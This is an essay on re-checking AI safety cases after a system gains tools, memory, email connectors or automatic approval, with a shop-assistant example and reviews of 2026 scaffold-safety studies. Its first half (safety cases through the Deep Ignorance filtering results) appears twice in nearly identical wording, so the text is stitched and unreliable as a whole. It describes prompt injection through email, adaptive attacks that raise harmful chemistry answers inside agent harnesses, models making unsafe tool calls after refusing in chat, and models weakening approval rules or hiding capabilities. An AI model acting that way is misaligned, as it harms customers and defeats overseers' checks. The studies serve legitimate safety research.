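# Re-assessing the safety of AI systems when tools, memory, integrations or autonomy change

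## What a safety argument for an AI system rests on

Re-assessing an AI system means checking, after someone has changed it, whether the reasons for calling it safe still hold. The most visible change is a new model, but operators also change systems without changing the model, for example by connecting it to a mailbox, letting it keep notes between conversations, giving it a function that spends money, or no longer having an employee check its output. Because the model's weights stay the same, testing the model alone would give the same result as before. Whether the system is still as safe depends on what the original safety argument assumed.

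### Claims, premises and evidence

Engineers in several hazardous industries write safety arguments, usually called safety cases. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition in UK Defence Standard 00-56, which describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". The regulator sets a goal, and the operator has to argue that its design meets it. The British nuclear industry adopted the practice in 1965, eight years after the Windscale fire. The offshore oil and railway industries followed after their own accidents, and high-rise housing did so most recently, after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

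It is less certain that safety cases make anyone safer. Habli and colleagues favour them but acknowledge that critics find little robust evidence that they are effective as a form of regulation. They also accept that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise, a danger revealed by the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft.

A safety argument has a main claim, which is the statement somebody wants to establish. The claim relies on premises, such as "the assistant cannot send money", and if a premise becomes false, the claim loses that support. Evidence (test results, design documents, logs) supports the premises. The reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim is easy to leave out. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point to a published framework for a frontier AI system that places evidence directly under the claim that the system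 poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument in between. Readers of such a case cannot work out which changes to the system would undermine it.

### The model and the system around it

Nobody deploys a bare model. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, a benchmark for AI agents in office settings, write the thing under test as

S = (M, H, E)

where M is the model, H the harness and E the environment. The model turns the text it receives into more text, some of which may be a request for an action. The harness, or scaffold, is the software that runs the model in a loop. At each turn t it builds an observation from the current state of the environment, s(t), and passes that to the model. If the model's output contains an action request, the harness checks it and, if the rules permit, carries it out. The environment (files, databases, mailboxes, web pages) then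 moves to a new state, s(t+1), and the loop starts again. The harness therefore fixes which actions exist at all. A model without write access cannot damage a file, whatever text it produces, while the same model with a full command line can.

A tool is a function that the model can call, through the scaffold, to read data or to act. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) gives the example of an airline's support agent whose tools look up tickets and issue refunds. A connector is a tool that links the model to an outside service or data store. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (2025), or MCP, a standard for connecting applications to servers that offer data, prompt templates and tools. In the later specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), tools are "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them by itself. A person "should" be able to refuse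 a call, but the protocol does not require any particular way of involving the user, so the use of MCP does not establish that a human is checking anything.

A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for one kind of task. Memory is a store that outlasts a conversation, and the scaffold uses it to give the model earlier material again. In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions in content that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from its user.

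Several organisations may be responsible for all this. The developer trains the model, the integrator builds it into a system, and the deployer puts that system to use.

### A shop's customer-service assistant

Suppose that a shop puts an assistant on its website. It answers questions about deliveries and returns. When a customer seems entitled to money back, it writes a recommendation, and an employee decides. The shop claims that the assistant causes no unauthorised payment and leaks no customer data. Six premises support the claim:

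1. The model declines harmful requests.
2. It can only write text.
3. It reads only the customer's message and a fixed help file.
4. An employee approves every refund.
5. A filter sees everything that leaves the system.
6. The tested configuration is the deployed one.

These premises rest on different kinds of evidence. Premise 1 rests on tests in which people typed harmful requests and scored the replies, so it holds only at the measured rate. Premise 2 rests on an inspection of the scaffold, which offers the model no tools. This evidence is stronger than the test results. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) argues that a missing tool is a stronger barrier than a permission check, because the model cannot probe the limits of a function it has never seen. Premise 3 rests on the code that assembles the prompt, and premise 4 on the fact that only employees have logins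 to the payment software. Premise 5 is true because text can leave only through the chat window, where the filter is applied. Premise 6 ties all this evidence to the live system.

The shop could now make any of four changes without altering the model's weights. It could add a refund tool that files a refund order with the payment software, which holds the order until an employee confirms it and returns nothing to the model. It could add an email connector that lets the assistant read the shop's inbox and send mail. It could add memory, so that the scaffold saves a summary of every conversation in one shared store and adds summaries to later prompts. Or it could switch to automatic approval, so that the payment software pays whatever refund the assistant recommends. The table shows each change on its own, applied to the original set-up.

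| Premise | Refund tool | Email connector | Memory | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declines harmful requests | No current evidence | No current evidence | No current evidence | Holds |
| 2. Can only write text | False | False | Holds | Holds |
| 3. Reads only message and help file | Holds | False | False | Holds |
| 4. Employee approves every refund | No current evidence | Holds | Holds | False |
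| 5. Filter sees everything that leaves | No current evidence | False | Holds | Holds |
| 6. Tested configuration is the deployed one | False | False | False | False |

Some of these entries depend on small design details. If the refund tool sent the order record back to the model, premise 3 would be false in that column too. The email connector makes premise 5 false because mail leaves through the mail server, which has no filter. If the integrator routed outgoing mail through the filter, the premise would be true again.

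Premise 1 loses its current evidence in three columns because the tests scored written replies to typed requests, which no longer matches what the model does. With the refund tool, the assistant also takes actions, and Bisconti and colleagues note that a model may produce a safe-sounding message while it weakens an approval rule. With the email connector, strangers can send it requests through prompt injection. With memory, a sentence that one customer typed in March may reach the model in June. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) associates this sort of delay with memory. The model may still decline harmful requests under all three conditions, but nobody has tested this, and experiments such as those in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) give reason to do so.

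The entries for premises 4 and 5 in the refund column are similar. Previously, only employees could enter a refund. Now the premise depends on new software that holds each order and probably works. A refund order may also include a reference line that appears on a bank statement, so somebody has to check whether customer data could leak that way.

A false premise and a premise without current evidence require different work. If the evidence is out of date, the shop can rerun the tests in the new configuration, and if the results are good, the old argument stands as written. If the premise is false, more testing of the same kind won't fix it. The shop has to make the premise true again, for example by filtering outgoing mail, or find a different argument for the claim, with new premises and evidence. A team that confuses the two problems may repeat the refusal tests after adding the email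 connector, get the same good score, and release an assistant whose mail nobody filters. It might also make the opposite mistake and spend money rebuilding an approval step that an afternoon of testing would have shown to be sound.

Premise 6 fails under every change, so its failure shows that the configuration has changed but not which parts of the argument are affected. Change-impact analysis identifies those parts by tracing the change to the premises it affects, and from those premises to the claims that need new evidence.

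A premise can remain true but no longer support the claim. Under automatic approval, the assistant still only writes text, but that text now triggers payments, so premise 2 no longer keeps the assistant from making them. The argument also depends more on premise 1, because no employee is left to catch the cases in which the model fails to decline. With shared memory, every reply still passes through the filter, but if the filter was built to catch card numbers, it may miss one customer's address in a reply to another. So the analyst has to check both that the premises are true and that the claim still follows from them. Aircraft engineers make part of this explicit in safety contracts, which state what a component guarantees if listed assumptions hold.

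### Safety as a property of the model

In the shop example, five of the six premises are about things outside the model. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally, in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), that with a few exceptions one cannot even ask a safety question about a model without first specifying the context of its use.

Their main example is phishing. A phishing email looks like ordinary office mail, such as a request to open an attachment before a deadline. The harmful part is the attachment or linked page, which the user need not show the model, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. They argue that the same holds for disinformation made up of true statements in a misleading context, and for most of the biology questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask. They conclude that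 defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email scanners.

The shop would face this problem as soon as it connected the mailbox. A message might ask the assistant to send the details of an order to a new address, which is routine if the sender is the buyer but the first step of a theft if it is anyone else. The wording is the same in both cases, so no improvement in the model's refusals will distinguish them, but an identity check in the shop's own software might.

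Narayanan and Kapoor limit their thesis more than their essay's title suggests. The essay is primarily about misuse, and they expect the argument to apply less strongly to accidents, bias or prompt injection. They accept that some content, such as child sexual abuse material, is harmful however it is used, and they do not call work on model alignment useless. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the system level, so a blanket statement in either direction is unhelpful. A reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that carried the essay, objected that a model might do something malicious without any user asking for it. That behavior would be a property of the model, and an argument about users who hide their purposes does not address it.

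The best evidence that developers can build a safety property into a model comes from filtering training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents about biology with possible weapons uses. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. The resulting models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and no worse on unrelated ones. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on some 300 million tokens of the relevant science. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times longer than models with safeguards added after training. A later paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in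 Protein Language Models* (2026), still ranks strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, but calls protecting openly released models an unsolved problem.

This property stays with the weights from one system to the next. But O'Brien and colleagues also ran an "open-book" test of 1,000 questions, in which the model received a paper's abstract containing the answer, as it might from a search tool. The filtered models did well. Circuit-breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its internal handling of a harmful topic, prevented such answers, but every defence failed when the researchers combined the abstracts with further training. They rightly note that a person with such a search tool could use it without the model.

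I think the experiment settles a good part of the dispute by separating two claims. The claim that the model does not know the subject is about its weights, so it remains true when a connector is added. The claim that the assistant cannot answer questions on the subject also requires that nothing else in the system supplies the answers, which is no longer true once a search tool is added.

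## What a safety argument for an AI system rests on

Re-assessing an AI system means checking whether the reasons for calling it safe still hold after someone has changed it. Replacing the model is the most visible change, but operators can also keep the same model and connect the system to a mailbox, let it keep notes between conversations, give it a function that spends money, or remove the employee who used to check its output. These other changes leave the model's weights the same, so a test of the model alone would return the same result. Whether the system is still as safe depends on what the original safety argument assumed.

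### Claims, premises and evidence

Engineers in several hazardous industries write a safety argument, usually called a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition from UK Defence Standard 00-56: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". The British nuclear industry adopted the practice in 1965, eight years after the Windscale fire. Offshore oil and the railways followed after accidents of their own, and high-rise housing did so most recently, after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator has to argue that its design meets it.

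It is less certain whether safety cases improve safety. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but acknowledge that critics find little robust evidence that they are effective as a form of regulation. They also accept that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise, as the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft showed.

A safety argument is meant to establish a claim. The claim relies on premises, such as "the assistant cannot send money", and loses the support of any premise that becomes false. Evidence, such as test results, design documents and logs, gives people grounds for believing the premises. The reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim is easy to leave out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the example of a published framework for a frontier AI system that puts evidence directly under the claim that the system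 poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. A reader of such a safety case cannot work out which changes to the system would undermine it.

### The model and the system around it

Nobody deploys a bare model. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, a benchmark for AI agents in office settings, write the thing under test as

S = (M, H, E)

where M is the model, H the harness and E the environment. The model turns the text it receives into more text, some of which may be a request for an action. The harness, or scaffold, is the software that runs the model in a loop. At each turn t it builds an observation from the current state of the environment, s(t), and passes that to the model. If the model's output contains an action request, the harness checks it and, if the rules permit, carries it out. The environment (files, databases, mailboxes,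 web pages) then moves to a new state, s(t+1), and the loop starts again. The harness therefore fixes which actions exist at all. A model without write access cannot damage a file, whatever text it produces, while the same model with a full command line can.

A tool is a function that the model can call, through the scaffold, to read data or act. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) gives the example of an airline's support agent whose tools look up tickets and issue refunds. A connector is a tool that links the model to an outside service or data store. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (2025), or MCP, a standard under which an application connects to servers that offer data, prompt templates and tools. In the later specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), tools are "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them by itself. A person "should"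 be able to refuse a call, but the protocol does not require any particular way of involving the user, so the use of MCP does not show that a human is checking anything.

A skill is a packaged set of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for one kind of task. Memory is a store that outlasts a conversation, from which the scaffold gives the model earlier material. Prompt injection means putting instructions in content the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to get the model to follow them as if they came from its user.

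Several organisations may be responsible for all this. The developer trains the model, the integrator builds it into a system, and the deployer puts that system to use.

### A shop's customer-service assistant

Suppose that a shop puts an assistant on its website. It answers questions about deliveries and returns. When a customer seems entitled to money back, it writes a recommendation, and an employee decides. The shop claims that the assistant causes no unauthorised payment and leaks no customer data. Six premises support the claim:

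1. The model declines harmful requests.
2. It can only write text.
3. It reads only the customer's message and a fixed help file.
4. An employee approves every refund.
5. A filter sees everything that leaves the system.
6. The tested configuration is the deployed one.

These premises rest on different kinds of evidence. Premise 1 rests on tests in which people typed harmful requests and scored the replies, so it holds only at the measured rate. Premise 2 rests on an inspection of the scaffold, which offers the model no tools. This evidence is stronger. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) argues that a missing tool is a stronger barrier than a permission check because the model cannot probe the limits of a function it has never seen. Premise 3 rests on the code that assembles the prompt, and premise 4 on the fact that only employees have logins to the payment software.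 Premise 5 holds because text can leave the system only through the chat window, where the filter is applied. Premise 6 connects all this evidence to the live system.

The shop might make any of four changes without altering the model's weights. It could add a refund tool that files a refund order with the payment software, which holds the order until an employee confirms it and returns nothing to the model. It could add an email connector that lets the assistant read the shop's inbox and send mail. It could add memory, with the scaffold saving a summary of every conversation in one shared store and adding summaries to later prompts. Or it could switch to automatic approval, so that the payment software pays whatever refund the assistant recommends. The table covers each change separately, starting from the original set-up.

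| Premise | Refund tool | Email connector | Memory | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declines harmful requests | No current evidence | No current evidence | No current evidence | Holds |
| 2. Can only write text | False | False | Holds | Holds |
| 3. Reads only message and help file | Holds | False | False | Holds |
| 4. Employee approves every refund | No current evidence | Holds | Holds | False |
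| 5. Filter sees everything that leaves | No current evidence | False | Holds | Holds |
| 6. Tested configuration is the deployed one | False | False | False | False |

Some of these entries depend on small design details. If the refund tool returned the order record to the model, premise 3 would be false in that column too. The email connector makes premise 5 false because mail leaves through the mail server, which has no filter. If the integrator routed outgoing mail through the filter, the premise would be true again.

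In three columns, the current evidence no longer supports premise 1 because the tests, which scored written replies to typed requests, don't match the new conditions of use. With a refund tool, the assistant acts as well as writes, and Bisconti and colleagues note that a model may produce a safe-sounding message while it weakens an approval rule. With the email connector, strangers can send requests as prompt injections. With memory, a sentence that a customer typed in March may reach the model in June. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) associates this kind of delay with memory. The model may still decline harmful requests under all three conditions, but the shop has not checked, and experiments such as those in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) give it reason to.

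The entries for premises 4 and 5 in the refund column are similar. Previously, only employees could enter a refund. Now the premise depends on new software that holds each order, and this software probably works. A refund order may also include a reference line that appears on a bank statement, so somebody has to check whether customer data could leave that way.

If the evidence for a premise is out of date, the shop can rerun the tests in the new configuration, and if the results are good, the old argument still holds. If the premise is false, more tests of the same kind won't help. The shop has to make the premise true again, for example by filtering outgoing mail, or find a different argument for the claim, with new premises and evidence. A team that mistakes a false premise for one with outdated evidence may repeat the refusal tests after adding the email connector, get the same good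 score, and release an assistant whose mail nobody filters. A team that makes the opposite mistake may spend money rebuilding an approval step that an afternoon of testing would have shown to be sound.

Premise 6 fails under every change, so its failure reliably shows that the configuration has changed, but not which parts of the argument are affected. Change-impact analysis identifies those parts by tracing the change to the premises it affects, and from those premises to the claims that need new evidence.

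A premise can remain true but stop supporting the claim. Under automatic approval, the assistant still only writes text, but that text now triggers payments, so premise 2 no longer prevents the assistant from making them. Premise 1 also matters more, because no employee catches the cases in which the model fails to decline. With shared memory, every reply still passes through the filter, but if its designers built it to catch card numbers, it may let through one customer's address in a reply to another. The analyst therefore has to check both that each premise is true and that the claim still follows from the premises. Aircraft engineers make part of this explicit in safety contracts, which state what a component guarantees if listed assumptions hold.

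### Safety as a property of the model

Only one of the shop's six premises is about the model itself. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue more generally that, with a few exceptions, one cannot even ask a safety question about a model without first specifying the context of its use.

Their main example is phishing. A phishing email looks like ordinary office mail, such as a request to open an attachment before a deadline. The malicious part is the attachment or the linked page, which the person asking for the email need not show to the model. A model that refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse ordinary emails too. They argue that the same holds for disinformation made up of true statements in a misleading context, and for most of the biology questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask. They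 conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email scanners.

The shop would meet this problem as soon as it connected the mailbox. A buyer might routinely email the assistant to ask for the details of an order to be sent to a new address, and someone planning a theft could send the same polite message. Improving the model's refusals won't separate the two requests because their wording is identical, but an identity check in the shop's own software might.

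Narayanan and Kapoor limit their thesis more than their essay's title suggests. The essay is primarily about misuse, and they expect its argument to apply less strongly to many other failures, such as bias or prompt injection. They accept that some content, such as child sexual abuse material, is harmful however it is used, and they do not call work on model alignment useless. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the system level, so a blanket statement in either direction is unhelpful. A reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that carried the essay, objected that a model might do something malicious without any user asking for it. That would be a fact about the model, and an argument about users who hide their purposes does not address it.

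The best evidence that developers can build a safety property into a model comes from work on training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents about biology with possible weapons uses. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. The resulting models did much worse on proxy questions for dangerous knowledge, and no worse on unrelated ones. They also withstood attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens of the relevant science, more than ten times better than safeguards added after training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) ranks stringent filtering as the most tamper-resistant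 safeguard so far, but describes protecting openly released models as an unsolved problem.

This property stays with the weights from one system to the next. But O'Brien and colleagues also ran an "open-book" test of 1,000 questions, giving the model a paper's abstract that contained the answer, as a search tool might. The filtered models answered well. Circuit-breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal handling of a harmful topic, prevented such answers, but every defence failed when the researchers combined the abstracts with further training. The researchers fairly note that a person with such a search tool could use it without the model.

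The experiment settles much of the dispute because it separates two claims that are easily confused. Adding a connector doesn't change whether the model itself knows a subject, since that depends on its weights. But the claim that the assistant cannot answer questions on the subject also assumes that nothing else in the system supplies the answers, which is false once the assistant has a search tool.

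Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also locate the difficulty in the tools, using a mathematical argument. They construct an agent that runs a harmless program p on an input x and then, if p ever finishes, runs a dangerous program q. The agent is therefore unsafe on x exactly when p halts on x. For some choices of p, no algorithm can decide for every input whether p halts, so none can decide for every input whether the agent does harm. This worst-case result still allows proofs about particular, restricted agents. A shop's assistant cannot run arbitrary programs if its only tool files refund orders, but it can if the shop gives it a tool for executing code. The shop would then have much less to gain from trying to predict the assistant's behaviour in general.

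### The BIG argument

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a similar divide in safety work. Research on frontier models is mostly "upstream", meaning it examines a model apart from any application, for example whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Traditional safety engineering is "downstream" and assesses a system where people use it, such as a self-driving car on given roads with given speed limits. The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, from the University of York, is an attempt to fit both into one safety case.

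It has four kinds of module. At the top is an ethics argument about how to balance safety against benefits, fairness and human autonomy, and about who bears the risk. Beneath it is a system argument that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, both inside and outside its defined operating context. This argument works from hazards to safety requirements and includes monitoring and human oversight. It rests on two kinds of argument about the models inside the system, one for models with a specific purpose and the other for general-purpose models and their capabilities.

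In the shop's case, premise 1 would belong to the general-purpose model argument and premises 2 to 5 to the system argument, with premise 6 joining the two. All four changes affect the system argument, so the case as a whole could fail even if the developer's part stayed the same word for word.

Some model behaviours, such as hiding a capability during tests or undermining oversight, worry Habli and colleagues in any context. Rather than label these behaviours safe or unsafe in the abstract, they want high confidence that the model does not show them, and then an assessment of the risk once the model's deployment setting is known. This position is compatible with the reader's objection about unprompted malice and with most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say. It does not settle how much new evidence a given change requires, and Habli and colleagues themselves call for case studies on actual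 AI systems.

They also say that a safety case has to be updated as the system changes. Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the work on frontier AI for arguing only that a model is safe when it is deployed, when a safety case should run from early development to decommissioning. Keeping a safety case up to date is harder for AI agents than for most machines. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), traditional cases assume a fairly stable product, fairly stable evidence and a process of change that people manage. In an agent system, prompts and tools change often, AI tools may select or summarise the evidence, and changes can come too fast for people to update the case by hand. At the shop, an employee who ticks a box to connect the mailbox has made premises 2, 3, 5 and 6 false, perhaps without knowing that a safety argument exists.

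## Safety tests of the same model inside different agent scaffolds

When the shop gives its assistant a refund tool, the old refusal tests are out of date, although their result may still hold. Researchers can check whether it does by giving a model the same requests directly and inside a scaffold, then comparing its behavior. Several groups published such comparisons in 2026. Models usually behaved less safely inside the scaffold but sometimes more safely, and the size of the change depended on the combination of model and scaffold.

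### Direct access, ReAct, a critic and map-reduce

David Gringras registered his hypotheses for *Safety Under Scaffolding* before collecting any data, which is rare in AI safety evaluation. He tested six models in four configurations on 2,617 items and analysed 60,112 answers. In the baseline, the model receives the question in a single call. In ReAct, the model writes a thought, may call a tool, reads the result and continues for up to five rounds. The only tools were a calculator, a text search over the prompt and a scratchpad, and the models used one in about a quarter of the runs. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model checks the first copy's answer for bias, flattery, errors and unsafe content, and the first copy may then revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a final call that sees the whole question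 combines the results.

The items came from four benchmarks covering social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), and the ability to refuse dangerous prompts without refusing harmless ones that sound dangerous. Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9 percent of answers were safe with direct access, 75.1 percent with ReAct, 75.0 percent with the critic and 68.6 percent with map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences of up to two percentage points as negligible, and only map-reduce's average drop was larger than that.

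The averages hide a good deal. The table gives each model's change in percentage points from its own baseline (Gemini's row leaves out sycophancy).

| Model | Safe answers, direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
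| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

Even these rows average results that moved in opposite directions. On the 500 sycophancy questions, map-reduce cut Opus's share of independent answers from 49.0 to 32.2 percent but raised Llama's from 11.0 to 29.8 percent. Scores on the refusal benchmark rose by 8.4 points under map-reduce, partly because GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 37.1 percent of harmless prompts, down from 57.1 percent. But a combined score can hide a drop in refusals of dangerous prompts, such as Llama's fall from 94.4 to 83.2 percent.

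Much of the map-reduce loss occurs because most of the questions are multiple choice and the scaffold rarely passed the answer options to the workers. When Gringras restored the options, on 200 questions and five models, four models recovered between 40 and 91 percent of the loss, while Llama recovered nothing. He also compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions, without splitting them up. On sycophancy, 33.7 percent of answers were independent with options and 53.3 percent without, but he scored the two versions by different methods, so the gap isn't purely due to a change in the models' behavior. The 7.3-point loss therefore doesn't measure how much harm map-reduce would do to a deployer's customers.

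The details of a scaffold matter as well as its type. DeepSeek's score on 50 bias questions fell 28 points with Gringras's map-reduce scaffold but only 4 with a map-reduce scaffold built in LangChain, a framework developers use for real agents. The workers in the LangChain version saw the original question. Writing only "map-reduce" in a safety argument doesn't describe the configuration closely enough for anyone to reuse the test results.

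The instructions inside a scaffold can also change the score. In an experiment with 300 bias questions, Gringras kept the number of model calls at four and changed only the wording of the review steps. Mild wording changed accuracy by less than four points in every model. Strongly worded instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. Most of the loss was on questions where the passage contained the answer, because the models too often said that it could not be determined. For some models, editing a reviewer's prompt changed the score far more than adding a ReAct loop did.

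The models only answered questions, so the study didn't test harmful actions, and its benchmarks cover fairly mild failures. Gringras built the software largely with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce loss to 5.6 points. He also found that detecting refusals by keyword, a common shortcut, would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of his five exploratory findings.

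### Chemistry agents

In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested four OpenAI models in five scaffolds that other researchers had built for scientific work (CACTUS, ChemToolAgent, STELLA, Biomni and DrugAgent). They sent 50 requests for ways to make a chemical compound more harmful, each in its plain form, in two reworded forms, and through an adaptive attack. For the plain and reworded requests, they sampled three replies and counted a success if at least one was harmful. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded, with the lowest and highest figures among the five scaffolds.

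| Model | Plain, model alone | Plain, in a harness | Adaptive attack, model alone | Adaptive attack, in a harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 2–72% | 56% | 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 4–50% | 2% | 38–60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 8–28% | 10% | 28–66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 4% | 2–4% | 2% | 8–30% |

With plain requests, STELLA left all four models as safe as before or slightly safer. DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2's rate from 2 to 72 percent but had no effect on GPT-6-Luna. Some harnesses also made a model safer. CACTUS, for example, lowered the adaptive attack's success rate against GPT-5.2 from 56 to 36 percent. A tester who used only plain requests on GPT-6-Luna would have found nothing wrong with any of the five agents, although the adaptive attack succeeded more often against each of them than against the model alone.

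The test used 50 requests, so a rate of 2 percent is a single success. Lee and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only once per configuration because of its cost, so we don't know how much its results vary between runs. For GPT-5.5, however, all five harnesses raised the rate by at least 36 points, which is hard to attribute to chance. The judging is weaker, because GPT-5.5 scored all the replies, including its own, and no chemist checked whether the harmful answers were correct.

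Removing parts of the harness didn't reveal the cause. With GPT-5.5, the attack worked on 54 percent of requests in the complete STELLA, 52 percent with its external tools disabled and 56 percent with its memory disabled. Biomni's rate went from 56 to 60 percent without its tools. The removals were incomplete, since STELLA kept a code interpreter that it needs to produce its final answer. Still, an integrator who responded by switching off the tools would have fixed very little. The instructions, the extra context and the repeated model calls remain possible causes.

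Lee and colleagues recommend new safety tests whenever the model, the system instructions, the tools or the orchestration logic changes. Their main results support retesting when a bare model is made into a complete agent. The results give weaker support for retesting after small changes to an existing agent, since disabling tools or memory moved the rates by only 2 to 6 points. Gringras's experiment with the wording of review steps is better evidence for that.

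### Refusing in text and acting through a tool

The harm in the chemistry tests came from the text of the model's answer, whereas with the shop's refund tool it would come from the model calling the tool. A model that has learned to write "I can't help with that" has not necessarily learned to avoid harmful tool calls.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared how models behave with and without tools, using 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three versions: an ordinary chat prompt, a prompt with tools available, and a prompt with tools and more pressure in the wording. Twenty fixed rules flagged unsafe tool calls, such as one that left a required approval field empty. Of the harmful requests that Qwen3-14B refused in chat, 52 percent led to an unsafe call in the version with tools but no added pressure. The figures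 for four other open-weight models were 29 percent for Mistral-7B, 23 for Llama-3.1-70B, 13 for Gemma-3-27B and 10 for Command-R-7B.

Qwen and Llama had refused almost equally often in chat, at 75 and 76 percent, so their chat scores could not have predicted that one would do more than twice as badly as the other. The published rates also imply that about seven in ten of Qwen's unsafe calls came on requests that a chat test would have recorded as successes. Command-R's figure is low only because it rarely called a tool. It did so on 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

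The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools, because the tool versions also named particular tools and asked the model to use them. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by keeping the text of each request fixed and changing its surroundings in steps. They used harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public benchmark for agents, and eight open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each model started in an ordinary chat. It then received a system prompt that encouraged tool use, but had no tools. Next it could see the tools but was told to reply in prose, and finally it was told to act.

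The system prompt alone changed refusal rates little, but refusals fell in all eight models once the tools were visible. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94 percent of the tasks in chat, 96 percent with the system prompt, 40 percent with the tools in view and 10 percent when told to act. Gemma-4-12B's rate changed much less, at 94, 94, 85 and 78 percent in the same conditions. The system prompt contained an instruction to make tool calls, which contradicted the instruction to reply in prose. When the researchers removed the tool-call instruction, Llama refused 55 percent of the tasks with the tools in view. Across the models, seeing the tools still accounted for 23 to 62 percent of the total fall in refusals.

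These results suggest that adding a refund tool to the prompt is reason enough for the shop to test the assistant's refusals again, even if the assistant can't yet use the tool freely and its instructions still tell it to write recommendations.

Part of the measured gap may come from the scoring, because Rodríguez and colleagues used another language model to judge the chat replies but looked for calls to the relevant functions when tools were present. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could, so the figures may not apply to models that reason before acting. In Gupta's study, nobody executed the calls, so the results don't show what a model would do after seeing the output of its first call.

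### Models that examine images with tools

Both of those studies used open-weight models, several of them small. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that accept both text and images, including leading commercial ones. Each harmful request paired a question with a picture, such as a photograph of a pickpocket at work and a question about how to do the same. The model either answered directly or worked in a ReAct loop, with tools that could label the image, enlarge part of it, read text in it or run code on it.

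All 11 models refused less often with tools than without them on each of three benchmarks. The rate of failing to refuse rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points. GPT-5.4 had the smallest rise, from 14.6 to 16.8 percent, and GLM-5V-Turbo the largest, from 38.7 to 51.3 percent. These rises are smaller than most of those for tool calls, perhaps because the model still delivers its final answer as text.

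The tools' output seems to have made little difference. When the researchers replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture, the models failed about equally often, at 34.0 and 34.2 percent. The structure of the prompt did not explain the result either. For the five commercial models, tools added 3.8 points under short instructions and 4.2 under the longer ones from the main experiment.

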